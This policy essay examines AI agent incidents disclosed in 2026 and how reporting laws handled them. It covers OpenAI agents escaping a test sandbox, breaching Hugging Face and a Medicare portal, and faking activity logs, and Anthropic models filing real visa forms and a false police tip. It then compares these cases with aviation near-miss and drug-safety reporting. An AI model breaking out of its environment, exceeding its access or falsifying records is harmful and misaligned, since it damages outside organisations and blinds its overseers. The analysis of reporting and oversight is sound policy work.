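Between July and October 2026, four developers of frontier models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during training or testing. Some agents had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents were the first real test of the reporting duties, which led to very little reporting. California officials decided that their law did not cover the best-known case. The EU's duty may have prompted two reports, but it is doubtful that the duty strictly required either. The public mostly found out because a developer, a victim or a journalist chose to publish.

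### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and ran them in an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that they had been trying to find the answers to the test. An internal research model did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

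Hugging Face detected the attack itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company announced that it had informed law enforcement and that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. It did not know whose model the system had used, but suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model with no restrictions.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. A day later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

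Between 16 and 20 July, the known facts suggested that somebody had used AI to attack a company, which would support the growing-misuse hypothesis. But OpenAI's records showed that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, which is evidence about loss of control. Hugging Face could promptly report the damage, but only OpenAI, as the developer, could report what caused it.

OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, told its maker about the flaw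 on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response.

Suppose a law had required OpenAI to report the 5 July discovery, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A 72-hour deadline would have given a regulator the report by 8 July. California's 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI wait until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A report on what the internal team saw in late May would have arrived before the attack under either deadline. It is much less certain that a regulator would have acted on it, since OpenAI's own staff had better evidence by late June and let the test continue.

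### Why California's law did not apply

SB 53 had been in force for six months when the attack happened. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The text of the law explains most of this. Nobody was hurt, so the clause on loss of control did not apply, and there is no sign that the damage came near the law's threshold for catastrophe.

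The clause on deception is harder to dismiss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the second reason the law did not apply: it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, so a regulator could have argued that the faked logs fell outside it. The regulator would then have had to show that the deception revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and Snow's answer suggests that his office didn't think it did.

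A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The limit is sensible, but this was hardly a routine cybersecurity incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, so nobody can check how officials would have interpreted it.

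At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The reporting threshold is so high that even this breach falls below it, so companies will usually file nothing whether they comply fully or ignore the law.

### Did EU law require a report?

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for the AI governance think tank GovAI.

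OpenAI also filed a serious incident report with the European Commission about a separate episode in the spring, when its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Reuters connected OpenAI to the episode on 4 September, and on 7 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the wiki episode met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents chattering on a disused website is a long way from serious harm to property. (Hennis writes for a firm that sells training in AI compliance.)

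The Hugging Face breach fits the definition better. The agents gained control of production servers and copied private code, which might count as serious harm to property. OpenAI has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. However, OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, and it is debatable whether a duty on providers of general-purpose models covers a model that never reaches the market. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack and was not a research prototype, which weakens that objection.

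The EU duty may have covered the breach and probably did not cover the wiki, yet OpenAI reported both. Hennis suggests that OpenAI would have found it awkward to rely on a narrow reading of the law just after promising to disclose more. The Code also makes it easier to report a doubtful case, because its signatories agree that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is some evidence that a duty can lead companies to file reports it doesn't strictly require, but it is weak because OpenAI was under intense scrutiny by September and might have told the Commission anyway. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has revealed when the wiki report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent it before or after Reuters published.

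### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took far longer to tell the Australian government about a break-in by one of its agents. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. On 19 June the agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

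The dates are unusually precise because a senator asked for the government's emails and text messages, which a minister released in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the sequence. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took 54 days to document the break-in and another 29 to tell the agency, or 83 days in all. Press reports such as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* usually give 84 because they count from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

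OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A 15-day deadline running from 12 August would have required notice by 27 August, two weeks sooner, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August.

OpenAI's choice of channel added to the delay. It wrote to a mailbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, which attracted hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. They noticed the email after about 36 hours. On 15 September they confirmed that the flaw was real, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September. A reporting law that names a recipient might have saved several of those nine days, because OpenAI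 would have known where to write and the recipient would have expected such messages.

The public learned of the Medicare break-in later that month from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. By then OpenAI had published a voluntary framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six incidents, but the break-in was not among them. Under the framework, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", although OpenAI intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. There are good security reasons to fix a flaw before publicising it, but the public may therefore wait longest to hear about incidents that affect outsiders.

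Services Australia, the victim, wasn't eager to publish either. Its security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. A breach can embarrass its victim too, so a system that relies on victims to disclose breaches will miss some cases.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anadolu Agency traced the faulty tests back to April. TechRadar reported that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. The models may have believed they were attacking a mock target, so the episode is better evidence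 of careless testing than of agents defying their instructions.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time and that none of these cases triggered California's law. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. The four-month figure comes from the TechRadar article, whose author works for a security vendor, so it is provisional.

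Two more episodes came to light in October, and neither was a hack in the usual sense. In one, Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. According to Hoefer, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

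In the other episode, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay of roughly two months. TechRadar dates the tip to 18 July and reports that Anthropic detected it 72 days later, which would be 28 September and fits Hoefer's account.

The public learned of the year's incidents through disclosures from developers and victims, and GovAI lists government evaluators as another source. An evaluator that counts its test runs can also work out how often agents misbehaved in them, whereas readers can't get that rate from a company's account of a single incident. The rate would be a poor guide to ordinary use, since testers choose situations in which they expect trouble.

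### How long each step took

The table gives the dates for the five cases with the fullest records.

| Case | Occurred | Developer detected it | Victim told | Government told | Published | First found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July; linked to the victim on 20 July | 20 July, though it already knew of the attack | By 16 July, when Hugging Face had told law enforcement | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Victim |
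| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the victim is an agency); cyber intelligence agency on 15 September | Late September, by the Prime Minister | Developer |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | May | Weeks before any public statement | Unclear | By 7 September (European Commission) | 4 September, by Reuters | Unclear; journalists made it public |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | By early October | By early October | By early October (the victim is a department) | October | Developer |
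| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | Early October (the victim is a police force) | October | Developer |

OpenAI's filings in Brussels are the only reports here that may have been made because the law required them. The Medicare, visa and police notices all went to public bodies, but those bodies received them as victims.

Most of the delay came before detection. OpenAI took eight days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to notice anything connected with it, then told the victim within about a day. Anthropic took more than two months to detect the false police tip, then probably about a week to pass on the news. A shorter reporting deadline would have saved very little time in either case. The Medicare case is the exception, because nearly a month passed between OpenAI's record and its email. A duty to monitor agents during training and testing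 might therefore speed up warnings more than a tighter deadline.

The fastest case is also the one in which the victim noticed first. That victim, Hugging Face, has a security team that uses AI to watch for intrusions, and few others will be as well equipped. The State Department and the Philadelphia police received false submissions that could easily have passed as coming from people.

### Disclosure without a mandate

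These events can also support the case against a legal duty. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face breach a day after making the connection, and five weeks later it published a technical report that described its own missed warnings in detail. It let two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. Anthropic voluntarily reported the visa applications to the government. California's duty didn't apply to these events, and there was no general federal one. If developers will disclose serious incidents anyway, a mandate adds paperwork and may make them somewhat afraid of admitting too much.

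This argument is partly right, because the voluntary reports were more informative than much of what a minimal legal filing would contain, and a badly designed reporting duty could make companies more guarded.

But OpenAI's disclosure was less voluntary than it looks, because OpenAI would have had trouble staying silent for long. Hugging Face had already published its account, told law enforcement, and found OpenAI's server name in its investigation. In the wiki case, where no victim had published a comparable account, OpenAI's leadership knew for weeks before saying anything publicly, according to Reuters reporting cited by Hennis. The Medicare case is mixed, since OpenAI told the victim but left the announcement to the Australian government.

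A company that discloses an incident voluntarily also decides what outsiders may investigate. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that three days after OpenAI's announcement, neither company had given the exact date of the attack. The outside investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Because the independent account covers only what the agents did, the account of what OpenAI knew comes from OpenAI itself.

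The strongest reason to doubt the optimistic reading is selection bias. Nobody outside the companies can count the incidents they kept quiet about, so the disclosed cases can't show that developers generally disclose.

These incidents are also too few and too closely connected to show a trend. All of them involve just four companies. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched old runs for misbehaviour, and a harder search would be expected to find more of it whether or not agents had become more dangerous. Even one case can show a gap in the rules, as the Hugging Face breach does for SB 53, but it can't show how many useful reports a wider duty would produce.

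### Proposals to close the gaps

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI defines these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's internal security.

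This is a real concession, since SB 53's triggers missed that kind of conduct and a duty to monitor addresses the delay before detection. But the definition closely matches the Hugging Face breach. It would probably also cover the Medicare portal, if non-public files count as confidential. It would leave out the visa forms and the false police tip, because the agents didn't compromise confidential information in either case. The quoted request also concerns monitoring and doesn't specify what a developer would have to report after finding something.

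GovAI's brief goes further, with seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to whoever is running it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
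6. Try out safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The year's events most directly support the second recommendation, because the Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic cases all arose in testing or other internal work. The first recommendation would have covered OpenAI's discoveries in May, June and early July, the only warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. It is also the most likely to flood a regulator with trivial reports, since agents in training try many things that fail.

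Attribution would have helped during the four days when Hugging Face knew an AI had attacked it but did not know whose AI it was. If agents carried a reliable identifier, victims could contact the developer directly, and investigators could distinguish escaped test agents from criminals' tools much sooner. An agent that evades its developer's controls might also remove its identifier, so identifiers would work best for agents that don't try to hide.

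The case for independent investigation is based on the limits OpenAI set for METR and Redwood. California's law doesn't require such an investigation, and GovAI points out that the EU's doesn't either, even when a company reports an incident. An investigator with legal powers could have asked why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June.

The recommendation on preserving data covers only developers. TechRadar notes that organisations typically keep security logs for 90 days. Services Australia heard from OpenAI 83 days after the break-in, so if it kept logs for that long, it would have had a week before it began losing its own record of the break-in.

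## Do reports of near misses in aviation warn of accidents?

GovAI's first recommendation is to make AI developers report near misses. Pilots have reported theirs for half a century, so aviation is a good place to check whether such reports give useful warning. The reports are useful when they describe a specific fault that somebody can find and fix. Counts of near misses are a poor guide to how dangerous an airline is, and will probably be no better for AI developers.

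### A warning that reached only one airline

On 1 December 1974, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 for its approach to Washington's Dulles airport. The crew started down through cloud from 7,000 feet to 1,800 while still about 40 miles out. Their chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the crash, *Boeing 727-231*. The aircraft hit Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, as Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’* recounts.

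About six weeks before TWA Flight 514 crashed into Mt. Weather, Virginia, in December 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA. United learned of this through an anonymous reporting programme and warned its own pilots, according to the accident report, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*. There was no channel for warning TWA's pilots.

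The official findings complicate the usual lesson that airlines should share what they learn. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, gave the crew's early descent as the probable cause. It also found that the FAA had not responded to long-standing concerns about what pilots and controllers were each responsible for after such a clearance. The regulator already had warnings, and one more from United might not have changed anything. (Many recorded close calls also preceded the 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan airport.) United's notice might still have saved the flight if it had reached TWA's pilots directly, because they could have stayed higher without a new rule.

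### How NASA handles a report

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme about five months after the crash, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it recognised that this would discourage people from reporting to it. It therefore asked NASA to receive the reports, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

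NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes an event or a hazard and sends the report to NASA.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs attention, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation able to fix it.
3. NASA groups reports of the same event and selects some for detailed coding. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up a point.
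4. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who keeps it as proof of filing. It removes identifying details from its own records and destroys the original.
5. The coded report goes into a public database.

The system is confidential but not anonymous, since for a short time NASA knows whom to call.

Reporters also get limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule inadvertently, the FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. To qualify, the pilot must have filed a report within ten days of the event, or of learning about it, and must have had no violation in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and events that reveal a lack of competence don't qualify. This immunity gives people a personal reason to report their mistakes promptly.

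By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. Over the last ten of those years, it sent closer to one for every 600. Some alerts concern small problems. In 2023, NASA sent one because a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart gave different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA replied that the charts should be correct by October. NASA has no authority to order a correction, and it doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

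### The compulsory reports

American law separately requires aircraft operators to notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire, a flight control failure or a mid-air collision. They report to the nearest field office and may have to file follow-up reports, according to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a guide for flight instructors. Most of the triggers are facts that a pilot or an engineer can check, so operators have less room for interpretation than an AI developer deciding whether an agent's action was "significant". The voluntary system, ASRS, excludes accidents from its immunity, so nobody can use a confidential report to escape the consequences of a crash.

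European Union law requires some near misses to be reported. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, lists occurrences that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and others must report these within 72 hours, normally to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. Anything else can be reported through a voluntary system.

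The regulation combines this duty with a "just culture", under which staff should not face punishment for acts or decisions in keeping with their experience and training. This does not cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The rule protects individuals, including from their own employers. The AI laws in force place the reporting duty on companies, so a safe harbour for an AI firm would be a different kind of protection.

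ASRS is the better-known precedent, but it is voluntary, so its success is only indirect evidence that a legal duty to report would work. The European regulation is much closer to what GovAI proposes.

### Heinrich's triangle

Regulators want near-miss reports partly because fatal crashes are too rare to show quickly whether flying has become more dangerous, a problem that the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) describes. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Alexander Wang calculate in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) that an airline averaging one fatal accident per decade has a 37% chance of having none in a given decade. By the same arithmetic, an airline half as dangerous has a 61% chance. A decade without a fatal accident is therefore about 0.6 times as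 likely for the more dangerous airline as for the safer one, so ten years of waiting gives only weak evidence of which airline is safer.

The obvious alternative is to watch more frequent events. H. W. Heinrich, who had worked mainly in insurance, published the classic version of this idea in 1931. He estimated that of every 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a disabling injury. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the disabling injury at the top.

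Wright's (2002) doctoral thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, describes later studies of the triangle. Frank Bird analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies and found 600 harmless incidents, 30 cases of property damage and ten minor injuries for each serious injury. A German study reported 70,000 near accidents for each death. The ratio evidently depends on the kind of work and on which incidents people count.

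Heinrich also claimed that harmless and severe accidents have the same causes, a claim safety researchers call the common cause hypothesis. Wright argues that both Heinrich's followers and his critics have confused this claim with the ratio. A ratio can't establish a shared cause. For example, a city might have 300 parking fines for every burglary, but better parking wouldn't reduce burglaries. Near misses can only warn of accidents if the two share causes.

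Heinrich's own evidence that minor and serious accidents have common causes was thin. He assigned a single cause to each of 50,000 accidents, apparently doing all the classification himself, and the last edition of his book, written with two co-authors and published in 1980, rejected the claim. It cited figures in which electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of the most serious group. A count of minor injuries would therefore be a very misleading measure of a factory's risk of electrocution. The safety researcher Andrew Hale similarly found that almost all the injuries that kept people off work at a Dutch chemical plant came from activities such as walking around the site and using the stairs.

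Hale's remedy was to draw a separate triangle for each type of event. A train that runs a red signal on an empty track belongs in the same triangle as one that runs a red signal and hits another train, because the driver may have made the same mistake in both cases. The outcome depends on whether another train was on the line.

Studies of rail incidents support fairly well the idea that near misses and accidents have the same causes. Wright coded the causes of 240 incidents at one British railway company, including fatal or injurious accidents, incidents that only damaged property, and near misses. Of 21 possible causes, 18 showed no significant difference in frequency between the three groups. The exceptions were training, procedures and errors from lack of knowledge. Wright calls this qualified support, which seems right because a sample of 240 could easily miss moderate differences. Some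 of the incidents also came from management inquiries and others from voluntary reports, so differences in causes might partly reflect who wrote the report. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses, using Dutch data on trains that passed red signals.

The evidence from aviation is thinner. In *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020) studied 16 French reports of serious near misses. They found some support for the hypothesis that near misses and accidents share causes. They also found signs that the factors that cause trouble and those that prevent it may interact differently in near misses and accidents, but 16 reports are too few to settle that.

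Hale's version depends on someone judging which near misses could have had grave consequences. The British railway scheme that supplied Wright's voluntary reports asked the reporters to make this judgment, and they rated a third of the incidents as potentially fatal. Wright suspects that some exaggerated to be taken seriously and that others imagined everything going wrong at once. A rating by the scheme's staff also proved unreliable. An AI law that covered only near misses that could have been catastrophic would face the same difficulty.

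### Do airlines with more incidents have more deaths?

Barnett and Wang tested the prediction directly. For each major American airline from January 1990 to March 1996, they compared the rate of non-fatal events with a passenger's risk of death on a randomly chosen flight. To calculate that risk, they scored each flight by the share of its passengers who died, then averaged the scores. A crash that killed a fifth of the passengers, for example, scored 0.2.

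If incidents predicted deaths, the correlations would be positive. All four were negative.

| Type of non-fatal event | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

An "accident" here involved serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, while incidents were less severe. Barnett (1997) had already pointed out in *World Aviation Safety Data* that removing minor events makes the indicator worse, although one would expect the more serious events to be better predictors.

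Reports per flight and the risk of death also moved in opposite directions over time. Barnett and Wang note that the major airlines reported twice as many incidents and accidents per flight in the mid-1980s as in the early 1970s, while the risk of death fell to about a third of its earlier level. Some of the increase may have come from better reporting, but then a regulator watching the count would have mistaken that improvement for growing danger.

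These figures are good evidence against ranking airlines by their incidents, but much weaker evidence that incidents and crashes are unrelated, because there were so few airlines and crashes. Only airlines with annual revenue above $1 billion counted as major, and there were roughly ten. With ten airlines, a measured correlation of −0.34 is compatible with a true value between about −0.8 and +0.4.

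The death rates were also mostly noise. Between 1987 and 1996, the seven large long-established airlines and their defunct rivals had only 15 fatal accidents in total. USAir had by far the worst record, yet Barnett and Wang calculated that if all the airlines had been equally safe, there was an 11% chance that one of them would have a record as bad as USAir's. In the three years after the study period, USAir had no passenger deaths on domestic flights, while American Airlines, which had a perfect record up to 1996, had a fatal accident. If the differences between airlines were largely luck, no indicator could have predicted them.

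Barnett and Wang conclude that incident data cannot measure how safe an airline currently is, but that safety specialists must learn what they can from every event.

### Finding a fault and estimating a rate

Near-miss reports are far more useful for revealing new ways things can go wrong than for estimating how often things go wrong.

One report can be enough to reveal a fault. Once someone had pointed out the discrepancy between the mismatched charts, the FAA could confirm it by comparing them, regardless of how many other pilots had noticed the error and said nothing or how many flights had passed without trouble. Similarly, a single crew's near miss at United in 1974 showed that a competent pilot could interpret the clearance in a way that would lead the plane into a mountain.

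Estimating a rate also requires a denominator and the share of incidents that are reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times in one year and report 10% of the cases, which gives 100 reports. The next year they stray 800 times and report 20%, which gives 160. Reports have risen by 60% although incidents have fallen by 20%, and nobody could detect that fall from the reports without knowing what share of incidents was reported each year.

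Changes in the number of ASRS reports are a poor measure of changes in danger. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the system's early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, though flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. They fell by 39% in 2020, much more because the pandemic grounded aircraft than because flying became safer. According to the FAA, whether people file depends partly on whether they have heard of the system and how serious they think the event was. Some file mainly to protect themselves after breaking a rule. The details can also be wrong, since even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an article in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, cautions that people often treat the database as statistically valid when it is not.

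Automatic monitoring solves part of this. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a month of ground surveillance at four American airports, which counted how often two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision. This happened 21 times in 253,360 encounters at Atlanta, eight times in 148,883 at New York's JFK, six times in 64,607 at Minneapolis and five times in 16,433 at Memphis. That makes about eight close calls per 100,000 encounters at Atlanta, five at JFK, nine at Minneapolis and 30 at Memphis. (The article says that near collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but its own counts make them slightly less frequent.)

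These figures have a known denominator and don't depend on voluntary reports, but they are still ambiguous because there were no collisions to compare them with. The researchers ask whether Atlanta, a busy airport with many close calls, may be heading for an accident or may have controllers who are especially good at handling aircraft at close quarters.

### Did reporting make flying safer?

Flying has become much safer since 1976. MIT News reports Barnett's later finding that in the safest group of countries, which includes the United States and the EU, there was one death per 33.1 million passenger boardings between 2008 and 2017. This improvement does not by itself show that ASRS deserves much of the credit.

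However, the crash of Flight 514 led to several reforms at once. *Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (2025), by the pilots' union ALPA, lists compulsory ground proximity warning systems, which alert the crew when the aircraft is too close to terrain, along with standard approach procedures, better pilot training and ASRS itself. The president of the Flight Safety Foundation calls a later generation of terrain warning systems a key contributor to the decline in fatal accidents. Such a system would help a crew in Flight 514's position even if nobody had reported United's near miss.

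It is difficult to measure the effect of confidential reporting on crashes by comparing countries that set up systems at different times, such as Britain in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997. Each was also adopting new equipment and training, and crashes are so rare that a real effect would be hard to distinguish from luck.

The best evidence on learning comes from *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016). The paper uses a regression that compares each American airline with itself between 1990 and 2007, which removes fixed differences between airlines. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of serious danger.

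Airlines can learn from near misses, but they learn least from those whose danger isn't already apparent, where a report can add the most. In 2000 a Southwest Airlines flight landed at Burbank, California, after a steep, fast approach, ran off the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had landed safely after such approaches before, and each success made the practice look more acceptable. In The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), Peter Madsen said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does. Even so, a risky practice that had always worked went unquestioned, much as OpenAI's hacking test did after the June alert.

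ASRS has probably prevented some accidents, because it has led people to correct faults that could have caused them, but nobody has a good estimate of how many accidents it has prevented.

### What carries over to AI

The case of United and TWA is the strongest parallel to AI. In 2026, agents from several developers broke out of test environments within a few months of one another. The breaches by Google's model came two months before the attack on Hugging Face. It isn't clear when Google knew of them, or whether the failures had the same cause. If they did, an early confidential notice to the other developers could have been more useful than Google's public confirmation months later.

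A fault in an AI model is also easier to generalise from than a pilot's mistake. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so one well-documented failure reveals a tendency that all the copies share, whereas two pilots may read the same clearance differently. Developers can keep complete logs of what their agents did and search them again once they know what to look for, as OpenAI did when it reviewed billions of past runs. ASRS has no such record of events that nobody reported. Logs lose this advantage if the agent can alter them.

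A near miss can be harder to recognise in AI than in aviation. Airline flights follow published procedures, so a departure from them is easy to notice. An AI agent may get a task that nobody has given it before, and its operator may not have decided in advance which actions would be unacceptable. Test environments are the most like aviation in this respect, because engineers can specify which servers and files are off limits.

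Aircraft designs also change slowly. Airlines fly the same type for decades, so a lesson about it stays useful for that long. Developers replace AI models within months, and a report about one model's behavior may be out of date by the time a regulator reads it. Reports about things that outlast the model, such as an open network route or a monitoring tool that nobody watches at weekends, should stay useful longer.

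The people who would file reports also differ. Pilots are trained to recognise trouble, hold a licence that immunity can protect, and are on board when something goes wrong. An engineer at an AI company usually faces no physical danger from the agent and has no licence to lose. The engineer may instead fear being fired or sued, and a licensing authority's promise of immunity prevents neither. The agent is the closest equivalent to a pilot because it took the action, but an agent that falsifies its records is hardly a reliable source of reports on its own near misses.

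Incident rates are harder to define for AI agents than for aviation. A flight is a natural unit to count because it has one take-off and one landing, whereas an AI run may last ten seconds or several days and may involve one agent or a thousand. Developers can count runs, hours or actions, but each gives a different rate, and outsiders generally can't see any of these counts.

Whether AI near misses share their causes with AI catastrophes depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If people lose control of AI gradually, an agent that escapes a test and reaches a harmless server is like a train that runs a red signal on an empty track, and reports about it could be excellent warnings. If the danger comes from systems that hide what they are doing, the visible near misses may come mostly from agents that are worse at hiding. A developer whose models became better at concealment would then report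 fewer near misses each year.

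## How does drug-safety monitoring turn reports into warnings?

A doctor whose patient falls ill after taking a new drug usually can't tell whether the drug was responsible, because patients fall ill for many other reasons. A pilot's report of two mismatched charts is easier to confirm, since anyone can look at the charts. Drug regulators therefore collect suspicions, many of them wrong, and search them for patterns that no single doctor could see. Several proposals for AI incident reporting copy this system, which works well for harms that are rare, distinctive and quick to appear, but badly for harms that are common and slow to appear.

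### From one letter to 1.8 million reports a year

In 1961 an Australian clinician wrote a short letter to *The Lancet* reporting an unusual number of severe malformations in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, a sedative, during pregnancy. Britain had no official system for collecting such observations until 1964, when it set up the Yellow Card scheme, in which health professionals report any reaction they suspect a medicine caused. Patients have been able to report since 2005, according to *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, a press release from the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator. The scheme now handles about 60,000 reports in an average year, including those on vaccines and medical devices, as Alison Cave, the regulator's chief safety officer, writes in *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*.

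A 1962 US law required drug makers to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025). The FDA now keeps such reports in its Adverse Event Reporting System. The EU's database, EudraVigilance, is one of the largest of its kind in the world. It received 1,765,581 reports in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Those reports concerned only about 1.1 million patients, because one case often generates several follow-up reports.

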